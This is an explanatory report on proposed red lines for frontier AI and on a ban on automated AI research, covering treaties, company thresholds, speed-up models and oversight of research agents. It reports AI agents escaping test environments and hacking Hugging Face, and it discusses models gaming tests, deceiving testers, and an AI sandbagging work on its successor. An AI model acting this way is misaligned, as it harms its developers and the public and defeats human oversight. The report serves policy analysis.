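# Red Lines for Frontier AI Development

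## What a red line for AI is and who has proposed one

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that developers or governments agree never to cross, or not to cross until they have met stated conditions. Since 2024, scientists, campaign groups, companies and heads of government have proposed such limits for the most capable AI systems. They share many concerns, including help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and systems that act or multiply beyond human control. By late November 2026, states had not turned any of these proposals into a binding international agreement.

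### Frontier models and their life before release

This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 governments and the European Union used a looser definition, which according to Computer Weekly covered highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task. Under either definition, a rule written for "frontier models" covers a different set of systems each year, because a model that counted as frontier in 2023 would be unremarkable now.

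A developer builds such a model by training it to predict each next fragment of a word in a very large body of text. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, to reduce its errors. The developer then trains the model further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks that software can score, which turns a text predictor into a system that can answer questions, write programs and carry out long jobs on a computer. The finished model is a very large file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model.

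Before a company releases a model, sometimes for months, its employees test it and use it to write the company's code and run experiments for the next model. People in the field call this internal deployment, and a rule that only restricts release doesn't cover it. Models can cause harm during this period. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta admitted to similar incidents during tests of their own models.

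Several large developers have published frontier safety policies, which set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a defined level of ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own policy and can change it.

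### The five components of a red line

Suppose governments want to stop AI models from spreading by copying themselves. A usable rule might be (with invented numbers): if a model is told to copy its weights to an outside computer and start running there, and it succeeds in more than 5 of 100 test attempts, its developer must stop using it until adequate safeguards are in place. This rule has five components.

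- The quantity limited is how often the model succeeds at copying itself in the test.
- The threshold value is 5 successes in 100 attempts.
- The measurer is whoever runs the test, say a government institute.
- The consequence is that the developer stops using the model, inside the company too, until it has the safeguards.
- The enforcer is a regulator that can fine the developer or withdraw its licence if it carries on regardless.

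Without a numerical threshold, the developer and regulator will argue over every model about how capable of copying itself it may be. Without an outside evaluator, the developer assesses its own models. If crossing the line has no consequence, little will happen beyond an announcement. If nobody enforces the consequence, the rule is only a promise, which a company may well keep but may also drop when a competitor pulls ahead.

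The example limits a capability, meaning what the model can do when a tester asks. Governments could instead limit behaviour by forbidding any model to copy itself without authorisation, whatever its capabilities. Or they could limit use by forbidding people to order a model to copy itself onto computers they do not own. Each kind of limit requires different evidence. Testers can measure a capability before release. Evidence about behaviour comes from records of what a model did, and a model that behaves well in every test may still misbehave later. A limit on use applies to people, so police and courts can enforce it much as they enforce other laws.

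Limits can also be absolute or conditional. An absolute ban would forbid self-copying models permanently. The example is conditional, since the developer may resume once it has adequate safeguards. Conditional limits are easier for companies to accept, but someone must also judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

### The main texts, 2024 to 2026

The earliest of the main texts came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated March of that year and agreed in Beijing, the participants proposed five lines and described the list as open to additions:

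- Replication and improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially add to anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological and chemical weapons conventions.
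- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Most of these limit capability, though the line on power seeking limits behaviour. The line on deception protects testing, because if a model can fool its testers, every other test result is doubtful. The scientists named quantities but gave no threshold values, using "substantially", "serious" and "unduly" instead of numbers. They were more specific about the other components. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a line. The main sanction would fall on countries,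 whose access to global markets would depend on passing an international audit of their AI regulations.

Two months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", a clause that CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) later quoted. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring its risk below the threshold. The commitments therefore include a conditional limit and a consequence, but they let each company choose what to measure, set the threshold and do most of the measuring, and they name no enforcer. For example, one developer could stop if a model copied itself in 5 of 100 attempts, another could stop at 50, and a third could decide not to test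 for self-copying.

At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate ministerial statement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they agreed that severe risks could come from models able to give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. This statement, too, does not specify how much help counts as meaningful. The signatories include the United States, Britain and France, but not China.

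The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, launched the Global Call at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. As of 30 July 2026, more than 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations had signed, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the AI company Z.ai.

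The organisers deliberately endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats to negotiate, but they do give examples. Their examples of prohibited uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and systems that pass themselves off as human. Their examples of prohibited behaviour, a category that includes what this section has called capability, include uncontrolled release of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication without human authorisation, and systems that nobody can shut down once control is lost. None of the examples sets a numerical threshold. The closest is mass manipulation by systems whose powers of persuasion demonstrably exceed those of human experts, which gives testers a human baseline for comparison.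 The organisers outline three layers of enforcement: a treaty, national regulators with powers to license, audit and penalise, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

One paper defines a red line as a prohibition that holds under any circumstances, but it also cites company safety policies as red lines already in operation. The passage it quotes from OpenAI's policy, however, sets a conditional limit, committing the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The difference matters for negotiators because a government willing to sign a conditional limit may refuse an absolute one.

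On 21 September 2026, a year after the launch, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a joint statement, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

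The leaders say something about who would do the measuring, but they don't specify which quantities to measure or what values would count as thresholds. The only consequence they propose is a meeting, so if a model copied itself in 6 of 100 attempts, states would gather to discuss it, but the Call would not oblige the developer to switch the model off. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also notes the missing thresholds and adds that the Call is not binding, while The Straits Times observes that it does not ask outright for a slowdown.

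Counts of the signatories vary by date and by whether they cover people or countries. At launch, 22 people had signed, representing 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. By 24 September, the count was "more than 27" heads of state and government.

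That last figure comes from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which the three groups published the same day to press the leaders further. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn. By 28 September, 22 organisations and 9 individuals had signed. They want governments to limit this loop until developers can pursue it safely. An independent authority would enforce the limit and require developers to demonstrate that their most capable systems, including those used only inside the company, meet safety requirements. Outside auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down.

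Of the five texts, this one comes closest to having every component. It includes a quantity, though one that is hard to measure, and sets out who measures it, the consequence of crossing the line, and who enforces that consequence. Like the other four, it lacks a threshold value.

Some campaigners wanted faster action. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that signed the RSI statement, responded directly to the leaders in Brakel (2026). *We must pressure AI companies* called for binding oversight and for immediate pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement. It cited the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, who had already urged the same.

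### The end-of-2026 deadline

Five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, no agreement had met it. The closest candidate is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive results. But Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, and that CeSIA, one of the two groups behind the Global Call, thinks it lacks enforcement power. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that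 the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the results that signatories urgently want, but the Canadian version omits the word, which may be a drafting slip.

A United Nations committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would confirm the UN as a forum for states to discuss civilian AI, and the United States and the European Union objected. Such a close vote over who should host the discussion does not suggest that agreement on limits is near. The day before, the UN's leadership was still asking for safeguards, with a new deadline of one year, according to the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish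 AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

The Global Call's organisers had also described a more modest result for 2026, which would be either a General Assembly resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers opening talks on a treaty. The Call for Control comes closest to this result, but its signatories agreed only to "explore" an institution.

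States have discussed autonomous weapons, the subject of one of the organisers' example red lines, for well over a decade, with discouraging results. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that on 21 November they agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, criticises the whole red-lines approach for this kind of delay. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (2026) that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. He would have the European Union and the United States enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion, and threaten executives with prison. The Global Call's organisers respond that rival powers negotiated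 the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the ban on biological weapons during the Cold War. Those cases show that rivals can agree, but not that they can do so within the fifteen months that the Global Call allowed.

### Whether such lines are too vague to bind

A more basic objection is that nobody could tell when a developer had crossed one of these lines. Even the IDAIS line on self-copying, which looks like the clearest, leaves questions open. If it is read literally, a single success in a hundred attempts would cross it. But it covers only copying without human approval, and a tester who tells a model to copy itself has arguably approved. Judging when a developer has crossed a line on recursive self-improvement is even harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* starts from the observation that most people in the field agree the risk is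 serious, but not on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

Proponents reply that the missing detail already exists in the capability thresholds that developers have published. The Global Call's organisers want governments to harmonise and strengthen those thresholds. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect make a similar argument about recursive self-improvement. They say that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and that governments should use those limits to establish a common threshold that outsiders can verify.

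This is a fair answer to the charge that negotiators would be starting from nothing, but it does not give them an agreed number. Suppose one company stops at 5 successful self-copies in 100 attempts, another stops at 20, and a third measures something else, such as whether a model can earn the money to pay for its own servers. Governments can choose the stricter of the first two figures, in which case the laxer company will object, or the laxer one, which requires neither company to change anything. The third threshold can't be combined with the others until somebody decides which quantity matters. In the Paris Call, ten companies accepted the principle of a common framework but did not agree on a common limit.

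The IDAIS scientists' rule on the burden of proof offers another way to handle vagueness. If a developer must show that its model will not cross a line, unclear wording counts against the developer, which gives it good reason to ask for a precise test. Courts routinely apply loose standards such as "reasonable care", and this works because a judge decides the case instead of the parties. The independent authority that the RSI statement's signatories want would fill that role for frontier models, but until governments create one, developers decide whether their own models comply.

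## The proposed ban on fully automated AI research

The IDAIS scientists' statement of 2024, the campaigners' statement of September 2026 and the policies of three large developers all include a limit on AI systems that improve AI systems. The wording varies, and how much current research the limit would forbid depends on it. Developers already use AI heavily to build AI, so a ban must define where ordinary use ends and recursive self-improvement begins.

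### The research loop and the people in it

Suppose a developer wants its next model to be better at mathematics. The work goes round a loop of five steps.

1. Idea: a researcher suspects that the training text contains too many near-identical worked examples, and that removing them would help.
2. Code: an engineer writes software to find and delete the duplicates.
3. Experiment: the team trains two small models, one on each version of the text, which occupies expensive chips for hours or days.
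4. Analysis: the team compares the two models' scores and checks that the difference isn't an accident of the test.
5. Choice: managers decide whether the change goes into the next large training run, and which idea to try after that.

AI systems have taken over these steps unevenly. @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press, describes three stages. In the first, AI writes code, analyses results and suggests improvements, while people set the goals, check the results and apply the changes. In the second, AI forms a hypothesis, runs the experiment, evaluates the result and designs the next experiment on its own. In an example Anthropic published in 2026, nine copies of its model Claude spent five days on an AI safety problem. People had set the problem and built the scoring system, and Claude designed the individual experiments. In the third stage,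 AI also decides the direction of research, and the improved system develops the next one.

The largest developers seem to be somewhere between the first two stages. Digi24's *Scenariul care se apropie încet de realitate* reports that an OpenAI employee told The Information the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments on human instructions and correcting much of the output. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found people still control the process and most of the benefit comes from using AI as an assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development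 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

People therefore keep mostly the first and last steps. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen of them distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of these researchers thought the hard part was judging ideas, since a model can easily produce a thousand of them. A doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which.

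### Why proponents single it out

One reason for the proposed ban is the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, which Field and colleagues found in 17 of the 25 interviews. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, adds that AI systems might pass quickly from human-level research ability to something far beyond it. Developers would then have little time to study one generation and apply the lessons to the next. For example, if a safety team needs three months to examine a model and its successor arrives after one, the company will have replaced the model before the team finishes.

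Errors could also pass from one generation of models to the next. If a model has learned to game its tests instead of solving the problems, and its developer asks it to write tests for its successor, it may write tests that reward the same trick, even if nobody intends it. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports one developer's warning that misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers wanted, could compound with each generation and become harder to understand. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Digi24 reports that Anthropic's researchers found that unwanted traits might pass between models through training data. However, that finding does not establish that the traits grow stronger as they pass, which the warning assumes.

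Finally, better AI research leads to better AI capabilities in other fields, including dangerous ones. In 18 interviews, researchers described automated research as a multiplier of other AI risks, and one said, "It just speeds up other threat models." A model that knows nothing about viruses could still hasten the arrival of one that does by designing its successors. Lermen argues that automation would also favour capabilities over safety. Developers and automated researchers can score a model's programming or mathematics automatically, but nobody has a comparable score for honesty or willingness to accept correction, so progress on those could fall behind.

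Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* responds to this last argument. Its author, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, points out that every leading developer's safety strategy relies on AI to monitor other AI systems, strengthen computer security and study how models work inside. A ban broad enough to stop AI from contributing to AI research would also stop this work. I think this is a stronger objection to a broad ban than to a narrow one, since a rule could exempt monitoring and still restrict the training of successors.

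### Where the texts put the line

Field and colleagues quote the IDAIS red line on self-improvement as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval", which omits two parts of the original. The original limits what a system is able to do, so a model capable of running the whole self-improvement loop would cross the red line even if its developer never let it do so. The original also requires people to assist, which means doing part of the work, whereas the shortened version requires only approval, which a manager can give by clicking a button.

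Developers' policies focus more on how much work AI does or how fast progress becomes than on approval. The table summarizes each threshold. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are based on the 2025 versions of their policies.

| Text | What crosses the line | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS (2024) | A system able to improve itself without human approval and assistance | Human involvement |
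| OpenAI, "High" | A model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help to researchers |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Ability, or pace |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Pace |
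| Google DeepMind, automation | A model able to replace any Google team working on better AI, at similar total cost | Ability |
| Anthropic (2026) | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | Pace |

Anthropic's share-offering documents, quoted in Hyperdimensional, describe its threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this as two years of progress in one. Because the acceleration must be attributable to AI, a company that doubles its pace by buying more chips has not met the threshold. Someone must therefore estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, though Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that it based this on the models it expected to build, not those it had observed.

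None of the company thresholds in the table is a ban on full automation in the IDAIS sense. Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" (quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, 2026). The company's threshold comes well before that, which helps safety because a developer that waited for full automation would get its warning very late.

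Hyperdimensional distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. Weak recursion means that a technology is an important input to making more of itself, as iron tools helped smiths to make iron. Strong recursion means that a technology plans and develops its successor on its own. The author sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion, and opposes banning the weak form. The author also supports laws that keep people in practical control, which is close to what the IDAIS scientists asked for. The dispute is over how soon weak recursion becomes dangerous, and the author accepts that it could significantly raise the risks from top AI systems within about a year.

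The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, is trying to define a line that developers could apply. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which ways of configuring a developer's systems call for stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations has practical appeal because an inspector can more easily establish whether an AI agent has permission to start a training run than whether progress has doubled.

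### How little a sign-off slows the loop

Suppose governments adopted the shorter wording, and every new model needed a person's approval. A formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised for computer programs shows how much this would slow things down. Take a research project that people alone would finish in 100 days. Let f be the share of that time that AI takes over, and s the factor by which AI does its share faster. Then:

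speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The term 1 − f is the time people still need, and f/s is the time AI needs for the work it has taken over. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

| Share automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people keep 20 of the 100 days, research can go at most 5 times faster. If they keep only one day, for reading a summary and signing a form, the limit is 100 times. If AI does the other 99 days of work 100 times faster, the project takes about two days, one of which is the person's. The developer could then nearly double its pace by dropping the approval. Field and colleagues interviewed a professor who said that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people from the loop.

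The formula also explains why the company thresholds differ so much from a ban on full automation. If AI works 10 times faster than people, a developer doubles its pace once AI takes over 56 of the 100 days. A fivefold speed-up, as in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, requires AI to take over 89. METR (2026) made a related criticism in May, arguing that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

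These figures rest on two simplifying assumptions, that research is a fixed list of tasks done in sequence and that enough chips are available for the experiments. But they do suggest how to write a stronger rule. If regulators want human involvement to slow research, they can set a minimum review time. Unlike a requirement for approval alone, this would limit the pace however fast the AI became.

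### What a human approver could actually check

Even a slow approval may be worth little if the approver can't follow the work. Lermen considers a case in which 10,000 AI researchers each produce 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. Lermen estimates that a thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one part in ten thousand of that output. If the number of AI researchers grows with the world's computing capacity, the readable share falls to about one part in a million after four years.

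The inputs are guesses, and agents often wait for experiments to finish. Managers also approve projects from summaries without reading everything their staff write, but here another AI system would have to write the summaries. Lermen points out that alignment research is still trying to produce a reliable overseer of that kind. People also tend to check a competent automated process less after the first few rounds go well, so an approver who has seen fifty sound proposals may sign the next one unread. The rubber-stamp objection is that a developer could comply with the rule in full while nobody exercised any judgement.

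Joshua Clymer and colleagues addressed the gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which starts from the IDAIS line and observes that nobody has settled what meaningful human approval requires. They propose four safeguards for developers whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even as AI takes over those processes.
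- They should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse the company's computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs or researching weapons of mass destruction.
- They should promptly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research.
- They should secure their critical software against theft by outsiders, employees and AI systems, if rapid improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

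The first safeguard addresses rubber-stamp approval most directly, because it requires approvers to understand the work and not just permit it, as the IDAIS line does. In the example of the mathematics model, an approver would need to know both whether the scores had gone up and how the agents had changed the tests. An auditor could check this by questioning the staff who sign the approvals. The proposal does not define "significantly" or "thoroughly", so it lacks a threshold value, like the broader red lines. The second safeguard is easier to test, since an auditor can start an unauthorised run and see whether anyone notices.

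### Whether the loop would keep speeding up

The case for a ban is much stronger if automated research would accelerate by itself. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. Let I be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. Suppose that

S = I^r

where r measures how well research pays off. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a day. So I grows at rate S.

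If r = 1.25, the developer must multiply I by 2^(1/1.25), or about 1.74, to double S. Because good ideas get harder to find, each doubling needs about 1.74 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only 1.74/2, or about 87 percent, as long as the last.

If the first doubling took six months, the sixth would take three and the eleventh a month and a half. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than four years. Chips and physics limit progress, so the model must fail at some point. At r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, which is steady exponential growth. At r = 0.8, each takes about 19 percent longer than the one before, so progress slows but never stops. In Lermen's own model, the rate of improvement is proportional to current capability, which corresponds to r = 1.

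So a modest difference in r separates a runaway process from one that fades, and r is hard to estimate from past data. Lermen cites research finding that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months. The supply of chips also grew quickly over the same years, doubling every seven months since 2022. Software may have improved partly because more chips allowed more experiments, so the record doesn't directly show what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

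The main objection to the model is that faster thinking does not speed up experiments. A researcher who thinks ten times faster still has to wait for the two small mathematics models to finish training. Interviewees raised computing power as a possible constraint in 11 of Field and colleagues' interviews, and data in 5. Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data, hardware supply or diminishing returns could prevent explosive growth, and refers readers to David Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of such growth.

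The model can account for this objection. Suppose that chips limit research so much that doubling S raises the rate of research by a factor of only 1.41 instead of 2. With r still at 1.25, each doubling takes 1.74/1.41 times as long as the one before, or about 23 percent longer. Progress therefore slows, although the same r produced a runaway process without the chip constraint. For progress to keep accelerating at this value of r, doubling S must raise the rate of research by a factor of more than 1.74.

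METR's study of Anthropic offers some evidence against a severe bottleneck. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks. But the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Outsiders therefore can't examine the reasoning. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Hyperdimensional points out that companies have also greatly increased the computing power on which they run their AI researchers. If that increase explains much of the acceleration, the pace depends on continued spending on chips, and a limit on chips would restrain automated research better than the model with a fixed supply implies.

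### Whether an AI system would want a better successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI system capable of improving itself would often have good reason not to. People worry that they can't guarantee the goals of a system more capable than they are, and an AI system would have the same problem with its successor. If a system wants to cure a disease and its more capable successor wants something else, the successor may get in its way or replace it. A system that understood this risk would hesitate to improve itself.

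Salib's argument works best for a system that has stable goals, cares about its own future and can refuse. The research loop that companies now run requires none of these. An agent that removes duplicates from training text is doing a task its developer chose, and if it declines, the developer can give the task to another agent. The argument also weakens if a system can solve the alignment problem for itself, because it could then build a successor that shares its goals. The finding that traits can pass between models through training data hints at one way this might happen, though a trait is much less than a complete set of goals.

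If Salib is right, a system that objects to being replaced might do poor work on its successor while appearing to cooperate. Developers would then progress more slowly than they expected and couldn't trust the resulting research.

### What researchers think of the line

Field and colleagues asked researchers whether red lines on automated research were a good idea. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, which is looser than a ban.

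Twenty of the 25 researchers identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Opinion otherwise divided partly by employer, with researchers at frontier companies mostly seeing a clear route to automation and academics more often expecting major obstacles. The company researchers said they had formed their view by watching from the inside as sceptics' predictions failed. Some sceptics replied that companies want to impress investors.

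On red lines, 19 participants gave answers clear enough to classify as in favour, unsure or opposed, and they were divided. Even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. For instance, a limit on programming scores is easy to apply, but a model could exceed it and still be useless at choosing experiments. A frontier company researcher thought that getting people to prove compliance would be "a nightmare". Another participant worried that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. A former company researcher made the best case for simple rules, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

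Almost all interviewees favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much of its research a company had automated and more outside visibility into models kept for internal use. Some preferred this to a threshold fixed in advance, which they expected to look silly later. That objection has some merit, but reports help only if somebody can act on them, and the interviews did not settle what a government should do on learning that a company had automated nearly all of its research.

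The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Seven participants had published on the subject, eight came through related conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who take the idea seriously were more likely to take part. The classification is also uncertain, because an AI system sorted the answers for the charts and a single author developed the categories for the rest. The study's summary reports that 17 of 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal or government use, while the main text reports that half of the 20 who answered clearly expected companies to keep them internal. The interviews took place about a year before METR examined Anthropic, and several participants who thought the question premature might answer differently now.

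## Measuring how much of AI research is automated

Field and colleagues' interviewees wanted reports on automation, but those reports would depend heavily on what each company counted. At Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026, AI wrote more than 90 percent of the code and led 26 percent of AI research and development. Staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while outside evaluators found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If governments drew a red line at 50 percent automation, Anthropic would be far past it as measured by the share of code AI wrote, but only about halfway to it as measured by the share of research and development AI led.

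### Code and engineering tasks

The share of code that AI writes is probably the easiest figure to collect. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's share-offering documents, that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the three months to 30 September, the company added more than 45 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024.

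Nobody claims that Anthropic is progressing tens of times faster than in 2024, as it would be if progress followed the volume of code. Writing code is only one step of the research loop, and when it takes less effort, engineers also ask for programs they would once have thought not worth writing. Claude's share of the code also doesn't measure how much control people keep, since an engineer who rejects three drafts and specifies the fourth in detail adds as much to that share as one who accepts the first draft unread. And because the share is already above 90 percent, it can't rise much further even if much more of the research is automated.

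A fixed engineering task avoids some of these problems because each new model does the same work. Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. An earlier Claude model made the program about 3 times as fast, and a later one made it about 52 times as fast.

This figure means that the program now finishes in one minute instead of 52, not that research goes 52 times faster. A gain that large is also possible only when the original program is slow. If engineers have already tuned the company's main training code to use 80 percent of what the chips can do, even a perfect optimiser could make it only 1.25 times faster. The task also has a clear goal and a score based on running time, which a manager choosing the next research project doesn't have.

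### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic designed its R&D Automation Index to cover all of its AI research and development, including the parts that produce no code. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it.

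For example, in a project to remove duplicates from the training text, a researcher at AL0 writes the software and runs the experiment without AI. At AL4, the researcher asks Claude whether duplicates hurt the mathematics scores, and Claude writes the code, trains the two small models, compares them and reports back. At AL5, the project would run without human oversight.

Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. By then, AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

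The index is a better measure than code counts of what a ban on full automation would prohibit, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model might overrate what other copies of it can do. Part of the rise could also come from a change in the rating model, if the company made one between February and August. An auditor could check for both problems by having people rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

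The other weakness is that a share of tasks can't be converted directly into a speed-up. Suppose the 26 percent of tasks would have taken people 26 of every 100 working days, and Claude does them instantly. By Amdahl's formula, research would go at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. So the tasks that Claude leads can't explain a doubling on their own. Most of the speed-up would have to come from tasks that people still lead with Claude's help, which fits METR's finding that Anthropic benefits from AI mainly as an assistant.

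Alongside the index, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, three times the number in Lermen's example of a workforce whose output people could not hope to read. Software checks each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 across more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand. About 50 urgent cases a week reach a person. These figures show how little of the work people inspect directly, but not whether the software catches the problems that matter.

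### What staff say about their own speed

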